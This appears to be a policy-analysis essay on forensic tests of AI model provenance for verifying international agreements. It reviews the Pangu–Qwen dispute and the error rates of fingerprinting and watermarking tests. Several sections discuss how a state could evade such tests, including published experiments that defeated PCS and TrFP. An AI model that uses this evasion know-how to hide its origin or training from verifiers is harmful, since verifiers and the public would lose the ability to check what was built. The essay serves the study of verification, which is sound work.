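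For each layer of a model, Yoon and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the weights in each of four matrices in the attention mechanism, which relates the words in a text to one another. This produced four curves per model, showing how the spread of the weights changes from the first layer to the last. They rescaled each curve to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, then calculated the correlation between the matching curves of two models. For Pangu and Qwen, the four correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927.

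The test uses correlation, which subtracts the mean, so it avoids Ko's mistake. The team left out LayerNorm parameters because it thought they were too easy to change. For the same reason, a low LayerNorm correlation alone could not have cleared Upstage.

The paper attempted some validation by comparing twelve models, and most pairs had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. The team also looked at several models with documented parents, including one that Alibaba had made by "upcycling", which means expanding a smaller model into a larger one with many specialised parts and training it further. The derived models' curves remained similar to those of their parents. Yoon and colleagues accused Huawei of upcycling Qwen-2.5 14B.

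Twelve models are too few to show how often an unrelated pair would reach 0.927. Two curves that both rise steadily from layer to layer can correlate well without a common origin, which may be why typical pairs scored so far above zero. Some pairs within the Qwen family reached about 0.9, and Yoon and colleagues attributed the range of scores there to ordinary variation among models that share infrastructure and methods. Similar methods might therefore also explain much of Pangu's similarity to Qwen. Yoon and colleagues called an independent origin extremely unlikely, but did not measure how unlikely. They were also careless in places, giving Pangu's claimed training as 13 trillion tokens in one section and 15 trillion in another.

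Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the charge. It said it had trained Pangu from scratch on Huawei's own Ascend chips and had properly licensed and marked the open-source code it used. Someone deleted the analysis from GitHub, but the Wayback Machine web archive kept a copy. The deletion did little to stop outsiders from checking the analysis, because the paper explains the method in full and anyone can download both models.

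Later validation helped the accusers. Zhang and Goldstein ran several derivation tests on LeaFBench, a public benchmark for such tests. They were promoting their own rival test, so they had little reason to favor Yoon and colleagues.

| Test | Overall accuracy | Related models recognised at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 81.2% | 37.4% |
| REEF | 89.2% | 63.4% |
| HuRef | 99.2% | 94.3% |
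| Yoon and colleagues | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| Zhang and Goldstein | 100% | 100% |

REEF rated every pair as related in the comparison by Tang and colleagues. It looks better here because the last column gives each test's results at the threshold where that test flags 1% of unrelated models.

The result for Yoon and colleagues' test makes their accusation more credible but does not prove it. Zhang and Goldstein note that the benchmark lacks several kinds of model, including upscaled and very large ones, so the error rate may differ for an upscaled model such as the one Huawei allegedly made. They also included Pangu in a separate comparison of 25 models but listed its origin as unclear, and they wrote that their method is not designed for direct accusations.

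Huawei could have shown its checkpoints, as Upstage later did, but there is no obvious public sign that it has, and it is still unsettled whether Pangu was derived from Qwen.

### Tests with stated error rates

A benchmark measures errors only on the models it happens to contain. Zhang and Goldstein instead calculate from theory how often unrelated models would look alike. Their test takes two models' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token, and finds the rotation that best aligns them. If one model came from the other, the rotation should be close to a simple reordering of the dimensions, or to no change at all. If the models started from separate random weights, the rotation should look random. With n dimensions and a score c for how well the best reordering fits, the probability of such a good fit by chance is at most about

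p ≈ n! × e^(−c²/2)

The factor n! corrects for the number of possible reorderings, since the test picks the best of them. For the Qwen model with the new tokenizer, n was 896 and c eventually reached 325.9, which gives a p-value of about 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁶.

A false accusation can be more likely than the p-value, which covers only coincidental matches between models with separate random starting weights. Two developers who began with the same random numbers would also get a match, even if neither copied the other. Zhang and Goldstein confirmed this by training four small models, using two sets of starting weights and two datasets. Models with the same starting weights matched despite different data, and models trained on the same data from different starting weights did not. The p-value also doesn't account for human error, such as examining the wrong file.

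*Independence Tests for Language Models* also reports p-values and checks them on real models. For unrelated pairs of models, the p-values were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be in a sound test, so a threshold of 0.05 would flag about 5% of these pairs. For related pairs, the p-value was almost zero, even after the researchers retrained entire layers from scratch.

Tests of this type limit how often unrelated models appear related, which protects a developer in Upstage's position. B needs protection from the opposite error, missing a real relationship, as Zhang and Goldstein's test did after 1.6 billion tokens.

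The provenance sets of Qiu and colleagues do limit this error. The procedure starts with a pool of candidate ancestors and 100,000 unfinished sentences:

1. Every model continues each sentence, and the test measures how much each candidate's answer differs from the suspect's.
2. The test finds the candidate closest to the suspect.
3. It shuffles the differences among the candidates, separately for each sentence, and repeats this 1,000 times to see how often a candidate stands out as much by chance.
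4. If that happens in 5% of the shuffles or fewer, the test adds the closest candidate to the list of likely ancestors, removes it from the pool and repeats the process. Otherwise it stops.

Qiu and colleagues achieved their 96% coverage with short lists. In the trial with two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the list contained 2.1 models on average.

The guarantee is strictly true only as the number of sentences grows without limit. In practice, performance levelled off between 15,000 and 70,000 sentences, depending on the setting. The guarantee also applies only to fairly light modifications. If B really did start from an older model but then trained it on trillions more tokens, the old model might no longer stand out, and B would appear to be lying.

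The guarantee does not directly limit how often the list includes an innocent model. The shuffling treats unrelated candidates as equally distant from the suspect, but one may be closer for an innocent reason, such as similar training data.

Judging all candidates together does help with false matches, which become more likely with each separate comparison. Suppose a test wrongly flags 1% of unrelated pairs, and A uses it to compare B's model with 50 unrelated models one at a time. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Qiu and colleagues found that when the candidate pool contained no true parent, pairwise methods became clearly less accurate as the pool grew, while their own method remained relatively stable.

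Tests that rely only on a model's answers can have much higher error rates. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies models from the distribution of their single-token answers and reports an equal error rate of 7.3%. At the threshold where the two error rates are equal, the test would reject 7.3% of genuine matches and accept 7.3% of false ones, or nearly 2,000 of the 27,060 false matches in the trial.

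In one of the misses, the test placed an Nvidia Nemotron model closer to Qwen models than to any version of Llama, although Nvidia had documented it as a derivative of Meta's Llama 3.3. *One Token Is Enough* attributes this to heavy post-training. If B had released this model and truthfully named Llama as the parent, an accuser relying on the test might have called the declaration false.

*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) matched all 76 derivative models in its trial to the right one of six families. But the test always chose the closest family, so the perfect score does not show what would happen with a model from outside all six. A separate check found almost no similarity among eight independently trained models, which is encouraging, but with so few models the true error rate could still be considerable.

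### Public tools for checking provenance

Outsiders can respond faster if they already have a tool when a dispute begins. Cisco's Model Provenance Kit, for example, compares the design, tokenizers and weights of different models. Its code is public, so anyone can run it on an accused model and on unrelated models, but people trying to evade detection can use it too.

Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Models don’t have passports*, checked the kit against Nvidia's documentation, which lists some Nemotron models as starting from Qwen's weights, some from Llama's and some from Nvidia's own. For each Nemotron model, they found the 15 most similar models in a catalogue of 184 and counted how many belonged to the Qwen family. They then ran a similar test on a tool from the company VAIL that compares models' responses to fixed inputs, this time using the 100 most similar models in a catalogue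 of 1,159.

| Documented starting weights | Qwen share of similar models, Cisco | Qwen share of similar models, VAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| Nvidia's own | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Whole catalogue, for comparison | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Both tools put the three groups in the documented order even though they measure different things, so the pattern is less likely to have come from a flaw in one tool. But the figures are averages over groups, and the ranges overlap, so a result like this would not justify accusing a single model. Some Nemotron models built from Qwen had no Qwen models among their nearest neighbours in VAIL's catalogue.

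The tools also give conflicting results for the models that started from Nvidia's own weights. These models behave like Qwen, but their weights do not resemble Qwen's. Chang and colleagues suggest that Nvidia may have trained them on similar data or used Qwen models as teachers, though they cannot rule out differences between the catalogues as the cause.

Chang and colleagues warn that the kit's similarity scores are not calibrated probabilities, so a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance of derivation. Cisco's own standard for declaring two models related requires evidence beyond similarity, which can be official documentation naming the parent and how the developer used it, verification of checkpoints, or an authoritative third-party analysis. Under a treaty with a similar standard, A's score would be a reason to investigate B, and the investigation would have to supply the proof.

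### From company disputes to treaty violations

Most of this validation depends on developers' own accounts of how they made their models. That works reasonably well for a developer like Nvidia, which has little reason to hide that it used Qwen. It would work less well for undeclared training, because a state that trained models secretly would not label them. There seems to be no public collection of models from secret training runs on which A could measure its error rate. A could train some models itself and write false declarations for them, but those models might differ from B's in ways that affect the test.

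Both disputes were also about company reputations, and both centered on whether a developer had copied an open-weight model, so each accuser could download the alleged original and compare it with the suspected copy. Someone alleging undeclared training may not be able to make such a comparison.

Upstage had good reasons to open its records, since it said it was innocent and its place in a government project was at risk. It could still choose what to show in the session. An innocent B might refuse to show the same material to a rival, to protect its training methods. Other states could not then treat the refusal as a sign of guilt, and B would have to defend itself by attacking A's error rate.

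## What publication teaches those who want to evade

An innocent B needs A's method in order to attack its error rate, but a guilty state can read the same publication and prepare its next model accordingly. According to the argument from evasion, A will then miss violations it would otherwise have caught. The argument has five premises:

1. The evader reads the method and understands it.
2. The evader can alter the trace that the method relies on.
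3. The evader can afford the alteration.
4. The evader can make it before releasing the model.
5. The altered model leaves no other trace that A could find.

Any state able to train a frontier model has people who can understand a paper on forensics, so A should assume that B will read whatever it publishes. But most of the tests described so far are already public, so B can learn about them even if A publishes nothing more.

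The timing helps A if B's model is open-weight, because A can keep a copy that B can't change, whatever B learns later. B therefore has to guess which tests A might have in five years. If B offers the model only as an online service, B can keep altering it after release.

B also can't easily be sure that no other trace remains. Tang and colleagues tested a change that needs no retraining and leaves a model's answers the same. It cut the PCS similarity between a model and its altered copy to below 0.1, low enough to classify them as unrelated, but the other five tests in the comparison still gave similarities above 0.99. If A publishes all its tests, B can check a model against each of them before release. Even then, a covert data centre's power use or employees may reveal it.

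Whether B can alter the trace, and how much effort that takes, depends on the method and on what B has to hide. A company that copied a model wants to remove the resemblance. In the example of A and B, the released model is unrelated to the parent that B named, so B would have to create a resemblance. Most published robustness tests measure how well a fingerprint resists removal. Tang and colleagues cite earlier work that found conventional fingerprints vulnerable to false claims of ownership, so faking a relationship may be possible, but there is little evidence on how hard it would be for a large language model.

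### Incidental and capability-bound traces

A trace is incidental if the model would work equally well without it. Many different sets of weights give the same answers, and an evader can move from one set to another without making the model worse. A trace is capability-bound if it comes from the way the model does something useful, so removing it should damage the model. If M is the original model and M′ an altered version, the loss of performance that the evader has to accept is

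loss = performance(M) − highest performance(M′) among all M′ that score below the threshold

For a purely incidental trace, this loss is zero. The evader also has to pay for the computation needed to find M′.

Tang and colleagues measured how well several traces survive ordinary development. They compared Llama-2-7b, a Meta model with 7 billion weights, with models that other developers had made from it, either by training it further or by pruning it, which removes parts of a model to make it smaller. The last column of the table gives the average for unrelated models in the team's wider comparison.

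| Test | Similarity after 13 billion more tokens | After 700 billion more tokens | After pruning to 1.3 billion weights | Unrelated models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| ICS | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| REEF | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| CREF | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| AttnDiff | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| TrFP | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.25 |

PCS and ICS, which compare weights, stopped detecting much of the resemblance even though nobody was trying to hide it. Training on 700 billion tokens would add only 3.5% to the 20 trillion that Upstage planned for Solar Open, so a state that had already paid for a secret run could probably afford it. Some traces in the weights are harder to remove. The one used in *Independence Tests for Language Models* survived the retraining of whole layers.

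The other four tests examine what happens inside a model as it processes text, and further training barely changed their scores. With REEF, CREF and AttnDiff, a high score is still weak evidence that two models are related, because unrelated models also score high. REEF gave the pruned model and its parent a lower similarity score than it usually gives two unrelated models. Only TrFP's scores clearly separated related models from unrelated ones.

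These high scores for unrelated models reflect a general problem with capability-bound traces. Tang and colleagues compared the internal states of seven unrelated models, after correcting the faulty similarity measure, and found an average similarity of 0.69. When they replaced all the models' weights with random numbers but kept their designs, the average fell to 0.46. Training had made the models more similar, probably because they had learned similar tasks from similar data. The features a model needs most may therefore be ones that every good model has, in which case they cannot show where a model came from.

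Mistakes differ more from one model to another. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, use them in a test that needs only a model's answers to multiple-choice questions. From a pool of 3,000 questions, the test selects 40 that meet three conditions:

- The source model gives the same wrong answer even when the options appear in a different order.
- It clearly prefers that answer to the others.
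- An unrelated model rarely gives it.

The score is the share of the source model's wrong answers that the suspect model repeats. On 770 pairs drawn from 56 models, the test detected 87.8% of related pairs at a false positive rate of 1%. The best of four other methods that also use only the models' answers detected 19.4%. But a model does not need its mistakes to perform well, so a developer might remove some of this evidence just by improving the model.

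A capability-bound trace also protects A only if the evader wants to keep the capability. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* compares a model's internal states when it processes harmful requests with those when it processes harmless ones. The difference reflects the model's refusal behaviour. In the trials, this fingerprint's similarity to the parent's stayed at about 0.97 or higher after compression and about 0.7 to 0.8 after developers merged the model with others. It fell to about 0.5 in two versions whose safety training someone had undermined, still well above the near-zero figure for unrelated models. But a state that wants a capable model may not care whether it refuses harmful requests, so it could give up this behaviour more readily than skill in mathematics or programming.

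### Kerckhoffs's principle

Military cryptographers have long had to plan for an enemy who knows their methods. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a cipher system. The second, as translated by Financial Cryptography (2004), is that the system must not need to be secret and "must be able to fall into the hands of the enemy without inconvenience". Part of the third is that users must be able to change the key at will.

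Petitcolas's *Kerckhoffs' Principle* gives the modern version of the principle, that security must lie only in the choice of keys and users should treat everything else as public. The textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity* gives a practical reason for this, that the enemy inevitably learns how a system works through mistakes, espionage, capture or reverse engineering. An army that loses a key can choose another the same day, but replacing a cipher system takes much longer.

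A keyed forensic test can follow the same design, with a public procedure and secret questions. Tang and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs's principle and tested it by acting as the evader. Using full knowledge of the procedure and 200 questions of their own, they altered two small models to lower the models' TrFP scores. The scores fell close to −1, the lowest possible, on those questions but stayed above the threshold of 0.5 throughout on the examiner's 200 private questions. Stronger attempts lowered the scores on the private questions only a little further and increasingly damaged the models' performance.

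This suggests that A could publish the TrFP procedure and lose little as long as it kept its questions secret. But the evidence comes from the test's own developers and from a modest effort of 1,000 training steps on models of at most 7 billion weights, and a state could try much harder. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks need further study.

The secret part of a watermark can be the rule for choosing words. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, use a secret key to divide a teacher's vocabulary into two halves, one of them called green, with a new division for each pair of preceding tokens. The teacher slightly favours green tokens, and a student trained on its outputs picks up the habit. An examiner with the key then measures the student's average probability of choosing a green token, g, in n different contexts. If the student never learned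 from the marked outputs, g should be close to 0.5, and the chance of a higher value at least as extreme is at most

p = e^(−2n(g − 0.5)²)

With 2,000 contexts and a g of 0.55, p is e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. Xu and colleagues have published the whole procedure and the code, but an outsider cannot calculate g without the key. On school mathematics problems, their way of favouring green tokens gave a p-value of 0.01, compared with 0.09 for an older watermark that reduced the teacher's accuracy by the same amount. The signal weakened as the share of marked text in the student's training data fell.

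In *The Shape of Ownership*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a model to use a secret set of sentence structures when it states its conclusions on one subject, such as mathematics. To check a suspect model, they ask it 100 new questions on that subject and count the conclusions that use a secret structure. Models without this training produce such a structure in at most about 3% of their answers, so the team set the threshold at 22, which should keep the false positive rate below 1 in 1,000.

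Sun and colleagues detected the mark in all 57 of their main tests, which covered three models under 19 conditions, including compression, pruning and machine translation of the answers into another language and back. The test flagged none of the three unmarked models. The mark passed to a student when only 5% of its 1,000 training examples were about mathematics, but not when none were.

### Why the principle does not cover unkeyed tests

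Once A publishes an unkeyed test, no part of it is secret. Anyone with the two weight files that PCS compares can compute the same score as A, and B can do this before it releases the model.

A therefore cannot rely on Kerckhoffs's principle when publishing an unkeyed test, but that does not mean A should keep every such test secret. If the trace is capability-bound, B may know exactly what to remove and still be unwilling to lose the capability that would go with it. If the trace is incidental, secrecy is A's main protection, much as it is for someone who uses steganography, the practice of hiding a message's existence. *Invitation to Cybersecurity* describes steganography as entirely dependent on obscurity, so it is likely to fail once the enemy knows where to look.

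Even a secret key offers less protection in forensics than in a good cipher, because a single alteration can work against most of the possible keys. There are about 10⁹¹ ways to choose 40 questions from a pool of 3,000, so B could never guess which ones A had picked for the test in *Stemma*. But Zhang and colleagues warn that their questions come mainly from one public collection, and that an informed evader could change how its model behaves on that whole kind of question. They suggest mixing several collections or writing private questions.

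### How a key wears out

A can run its questions on an open-weight model as often as it likes, on its own computers, where B can't see them. If the model is available only online, every question passes through B's servers, so B could record the questions and learn to recognise them. Zhang and colleagues exclude this possibility from their trials by assuming that the provider does not filter or alter its answers. Sun and colleagues try to avoid recognition by asking ordinary questions about mathematics or medicine, but they concede that someone who watched many such checks over a long period might work out part of the secret.

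A also uses up a key when it shows the questions to doubters in other states, because it then needs new ones for the next case. Replacing them is fairly easy with TrFP, whose scores become stable with about 100 to 200 questions. It separated one related model from six unrelated ones with each of five different question collections. The test in *Stemma* needs many more questions, since a pool of 1,000 gave noticeably weaker results than one of 3,000. For that test, A would have to write thousands of private questions to obtain 40 good ones.

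Planted marks are harder to renew. A developer could start marking its outputs with a new key, but a student model that has already learned from the old outputs carries the old mark. The developer must keep the old key secret for as long as it wants to test such students. This falls short of Kerckhoffs's third requirement, that the key can be changed at will, because the developer can change it only for future models.

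### How long a secret method stays secret

Advocates of publication can reply that secrecy only delays what the evader will learn anyway. Other researchers may discover the same method, and analysts who change jobs may reveal it. Even if A explains nothing, B learns from an accusation that at least one trace survived in the accused model. B can then compare how it made that model with how it made the ones A did not accuse.

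Other researchers seem likely to rediscover a secret detection method. Researchers in Shanghai, Oxford, Chongqing, Pittsburgh and Texas published new tests of model provenance in 2026, and many of these tests build on similar ideas. If A's intelligence service has a secret method, a university researcher may well be working on something close to it.

In cryptography, the delay between a secret discovery and its independent rediscovery has varied widely. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, devised a form of public-key encryption in 1973, and three researchers at MIT independently reinvented it in 1977. IBM researchers knew of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful code-breaking technique, by 1974, but academics did not publish it until 1990. At the current pace, even four years would cover many generations of AI models, so a secret can be worth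 keeping even though it will eventually come out.

B would also learn less from rediscovering a method than from reading a published account of it. B may learn that a trace exists without knowing whether A tests for it, or what score A considers suspicious. It might then spend money hiding traces that A does not test for, and it could not be sure it had hidden the right one.

### Deterrence by known tests

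A test that B does not know about cannot discourage B from breaking the agreement. B's decision depends on its own estimate of the chance of being caught, which may be far from the true one. If G is what B gains from a violation, L is what it loses if A catches it, and p is B's estimate of that chance, B has a reason to cheat when

G > p × L

Suppose B would gain 30 from a violation (G) and lose 100 if caught (L). A has a secret test that would catch 80% of violations, but B thinks its chance of being caught is only 10%. B expects to gain 30 and lose 10, so it goes ahead, and A probably catches it. If A had instead published a test that catches 50% of violations, B would have expected to gain 30 and lose 50, so it would have had no reason to start.

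Publication also gives B the chance to evade the test. Suppose B can lower its risk from 50% to 15% by altering the model. If the extra computation and lost performance reduce B's gain by 10, B still expects to gain 5 (30 − 10 − 15). If they reduce it by 20, B expects to lose 5 and does better to comply. A published test for a capability-bound trace can therefore deter B even though B knows everything about it. If the trace is incidental, publication may do little except show B how to prepare.

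A could try to deter B without publication by announcing that it has a test and refusing to describe it. B might suspect a bluff, since any state can make such an announcement. But if A correctly accused B, B would know the charge was true and be convinced that the test was real, even while other states still doubted the charge. After that, B might fear A's secret tests more than published ones, because it could not practice evading them.

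A published test can also help B's government police its own companies. If officials suspect that a company secretly trained a model, they can test the model before its release and avoid embarrassment to the state.

### The comparison with nuclear test monitoring

Nuclear test monitoring shows that a detection system can remain useful even when potential violators know how it works. Around 1959, physicists at RAND publicly described how to muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a cavity. The United States tried this in Mississippi in 1966 and found that it made the seismic signal roughly 70 times weaker.

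Seismologists nevertheless continued to publish their detection methods, so scientists in many countries could measure how serious the problem was, look for ways around it and build better instruments. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is still not in force, set up a worldwide monitoring network that shares its data with member states, so they can analyse the recordings themselves rather than rely on an accuser.

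Openness about how nuclear tests are detected worked partly because an underground explosion almost inevitably sends some of its energy into the surrounding rock, producing a seismic signal. Setting off the explosion in a cavity can weaken the signal, but a bigger explosion needs a bigger cavity, which is expensive to dig and hard to conceal. Radioactive gas may also escape. A state can know all this and still decide that a hidden test is too risky.

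AI forensics lacks some of the advantages of nuclear test monitoring. A state that wants to practice muffling a nuclear test has to set off an explosion, and each one is a violation that others may detect. A party hiding AI training can practice against a published forensic test on its own computers as often as it likes, and nobody outside will notice. Removing an incidental trace of training may also take far less work than excavating a cavity to muffle an explosion.

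The laws governing seismic waves stay the same, while developers keep changing how they build models. Tang and colleagues say TrFP's performance on a broader range of designs remains to be seen. Seismologists have also recorded thousands of earthquakes and many acknowledged nuclear tests, so they know what both look like, whereas A lacks a similar record of secret training runs.

A can run new tests on an open-weight model for as long as it keeps the file, including tests that nobody had thought of when B released the model. In this respect, A is better placed than a seismologist, who can reanalyse an old recording of an explosion but cannot take new measurements of it.

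## Weighing credibility against lost detection

A finding of undeclared training has consequences for B only if A detects the violation and other states accept the finding. Secrecy protects detection and publication helps acceptance, so A can compare the two policies by multiplying two probabilities:

chance of consequences = chance of detection × chance of acceptance

Acceptance here means that enough states believe the finding to act on it, for instance through joint sanctions. Suppose A's method detects 80% of violations if A keeps it secret, but other states accept only 30% of the findings. If A publishes the method, evasion cuts detection to 50%, while acceptance rises to 80%. These are invented numbers, and they give

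secrecy: 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24

publication: 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40

Out of 100 violations, the secret method would catch 80, but only 24 would have consequences. The published method would catch 50, and 40 would have consequences. Publication is better unless it cuts the number caught below 30, because 80% of 30 is 24, the same number that would have consequences under the secret method.

If d stands for detection and a for acceptance, publication is better when

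d(published) / d(secret) > a(secret) / a(published)

In the example, the left side, which is the share of detection that survives publication, is 62.5%, and the right side is 37.5%. A therefore needs to know only what share of its detection it would lose by publishing and how much secrecy reduces acceptance. It does not need to know how many violations occur, or even exactly how many it would catch.

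### Assumptions that reverse the answer

Nobody seems to have measured either of these for a real forensic method. The table, which again uses invented numbers, shows how the answer changes with different assumptions.

| Case | Secrecy | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 |
| B can remove the trace cheaply | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 |
| A only needs to convince its allies | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 |
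| Other states reject almost any evidence | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 |
| The test has a secret key | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 | 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60 |

Secrecy is better in the second row because publication destroys most of the detection. This could happen with a test like PCS, which Tang and colleagues defeated without retraining the model or changing its answers. In the next two rows, A loses as much detection by publishing as in the original example but gains little or no acceptance. A loses little detection by publishing a keyed test.

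Acceptance may also rise suddenly. In the earlier example of Bayes's rule, outside checks raised an observer's confidence in an accusation from 43% to 96%. A government that wants to be 90% sure before it imposes sanctions would reject the finding without those checks and accept it with them. A smaller improvement, say to 80%, would not change its decision, even if A gave up a lot of detection to achieve it.

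### What the calculation leaves out

The example treats one release in isolation. If B has already released an open-weight model, publishing the method can't reduce detection for that model, so the chance of consequences would be 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, compared with 0.24 under secrecy. But suppose B learns enough from the publication that A detects only 10% of later violations. Each later violation would then have a 0.08 chance of consequences, while under secrecy the chance would still be 0.24. Counting the first release, the expected number of violations with consequences would be higher under publication after three releases, but lower after four.

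Secrecy might lose its value over that time too, if the method leaks or someone else discovers it. Some theoretical work supports keeping secrets over several rounds. In *Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker-defender signaling game*, Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz (2010) found that a defender who faces repeated attacks can get more security for its money through secrecy and deception. They contrast this with an earlier one-period game in which truthful disclosure was always at least as good as secrecy. The players in that game had complete information, so secrecy could achieve little. Neither game requires the defender to convince anyone else that an attack took place.

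The calculation also ignores false accusations, which do more harm if other states believe them. Take the 1,000 situations from the example of Bayes's rule, with 200 violations and 8 false accusations. With detection and acceptance as in the original example:

| | Secrecy | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| True findings that other states accept | 48 | 80 |
| False accusations that other states accept | 2.4 | 6.4 |

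Publication adds 32 accepted true findings and 4 accepted false ones, so it is the better policy unless a false finding does more than eight times as much harm as a true one does good. If outside scientists used the published method to expose half of the false findings, publication would add only 0.8 accepted false findings, and that threshold would rise from eight times to 40 times.

Outsiders may also improve the method. If their corrections raised detection from 0.5 to 0.6, the result for publication would rise from 0.40 to 0.48. They might instead find that the method does not work, which would hurt A's accusation but help the agreement.

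A small difference in the chance of consequences can matter much more when it determines whether B is deterred. With the gain of 30 and loss of 100 used earlier, a 0.24 chance would not deter B, but a 0.40 chance would, provided B knew the odds.

### Who gains from disclosure

The most important number in the calculation is how much detection A loses, which depends on how much publication helps an evader. A similar question arises in computer security, where experts often say there is "no security through obscurity", while soldiers say that "loose lips sink ships". The American law professor Peter Swire (2004) argues in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* that either can be right, depending on how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. This gives four categories, though the forensic examples in the table are not Swire's.

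| Swire's category | Help to attackers | Help to defenders | Possible forensic example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open source | Low | High | A keyed test that many states could use and improve |
| Military and intelligence | High | Low | A simple test for an easily removed trace, which outsiders could hardly improve |
| Information sharing | High | High | An unproven test in which outsiders might find mistakes and evaders might find a way around it |
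| Public domain | Low | Low | A test that everyone has already studied |

The value of secrecy depends largely on whether attackers can learn by trying. In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, an early draft of the theory, Swire (2001) contrasts a leaf-covered pit with a hidden camera. An intruder who finds the pit can tell others how to avoid it. But an intruder can walk past the camera many times without learning that it is there, unless the owner publishes the pictures, which may reveal the camera's position.

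If A keeps its forensic test secret, B can release one model after another without learning what A looks for, though an accusation may reveal it. If A publishes an unkeyed test, one that doesn't rely on a secret key, B can practice evading it in private.

For defenders, an agreement between states has much in common with open-source software. Swire thinks disclosure helps defenders most when there are many of them, when nobody can share information with only the friendly ones, and when no hierarchy can order them to adopt a defence. Many states might want to use A's test, but A cannot order them to, and anything it sends to all of them will also reach B. Publishing an unkeyed test for an incidental trace could therefore help both sides a great deal, which puts it in the information-sharing category and leaves A without a clear answer.

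It is also hard to estimate how much disclosure helps attackers. Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, objected that defenders may underestimate how much attackers learn and then make bad decisions. Swire replied in a comment that this is often hard to estimate, but that surveillance seemed the one clear case for secrecy. An intelligence service may instead overestimate how much attackers would learn. Swire argues in his 2001 draft that government agencies have strong incentives to keep more secret than is good for society, because they face no market test. A should therefore be wary if the only estimate of lost detection comes from the service that owns the method.

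A company that supplies A with a method may want it kept secret for reasons other than security. Swire's follow-up paper, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, separates the security motive from the wish to stay ahead of competitors. Only the security motive belongs in A's calculation of lost detection.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask whether publishing AI research does more to help people who would misuse it or people who would prevent the misuse. They are more pessimistic about publication than advocates of open source are. A programmer can often fix a software flaw within weeks and send the fix to every user, but many misuses of AI exploit social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, which are harder to change. They tentatively conclude that publication will reduce security in a significant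 fraction of cases.

On the attacker's side, they consider whether the attacker would have obtained the knowledge anyway, whether it can understand and apply the knowledge, and whether defensive knowledge also helps with attack. Their example of the last is the design of a detection system, which can show an attacker how to avoid detection.

If a forensic test is published, states could evade it by releasing only the models that pass. Researchers at the University of Washington found a similar problem with Grover, a program they built to generate fake news. When they removed the articles that their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect unless they trained the detector on many of them. To repair the forensic test, a verifier would likewise need many examples of the models that evaded it, and it has no obvious way to get them.

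According to Shevlane and Dafoe, publication helps an attacker most in a "Goldilocks zone", where the attacker is skilled enough to use a result but not to discover it alone. A state with a competent but small AI industry might fit this description better than one at the frontier. They also suggest that code matters less to the most capable attackers, who can write their own from a paper. Withholding the code would therefore do little to stop B if A had described the method in full.

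There is some evidence from computer security that disclosure helps attackers. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared software flaws that became fully public with flaws that their discoverers disclosed in a limited way. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more targets, and it raised the risk of a first attack. But the study covers a whole population of attackers, some of whom presumably could not have found the flaws themselves, so the effect on a single frontier state could be smaller.

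Shevlane and Dafoe's account suggests that B gains little from publication because its own scientists could make the same discovery. On Swire's account, B also needs to know how A defends itself, which B's own research will not reveal. Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning fits the scientific principle behind a test, while Swire's fits A's choice of tests and thresholds. A could therefore lose little by publishing the principle but a lot by publishing its tests and thresholds.

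Swire also disagrees with Shevlane and Dafoe about results that are already partly public. Swire thinks disclosure helps attackers less if they already know the information. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to disregard the argument that a paper adds little to the existing literature, or that another group will soon publish the same thing, and to ask what decision they want the whole field to make. This is reasonable advice for a research community that could adopt a common rule, but A cannot stop universities in other countries from publishing, so it would be odd for A to ignore what they are likely to do.

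Neither account considers states that doubt a finding. In both, publication helps defenders by improving their defences, while A mostly wants other states to believe what its method has already found. Swire comes closest in his 2001 draft, where he says openness can make a system's owner more accountable, for instance by letting others verify that it obeys the law. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave out benefits other than security, so their conclusion doesn't rule out publishing a method even when doing so makes evasion easier, if enough states would otherwise refuse to believe the finding.

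### When the accused do not know the rule

The example assumes that secrecy improves detection. Researchers in strategic classification, the study of decision rules that people try to game, have asked whether hiding a rule makes its decisions more accurate, though they usually assume that everyone knows the rule. A bank, for instance, expects applicants to improve their credit records just enough to get a loan, so it sets a higher standard.

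Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, suppose instead that the bank hides its rule. Applicants see a sample of past decisions, guess the rule from them and change their records to satisfy the guess. The bank does not know what they have guessed. The "price of opacity" is the resulting change in the bank's error rate:

price of opacity = error rate with a hidden rule − error rate with a public rule

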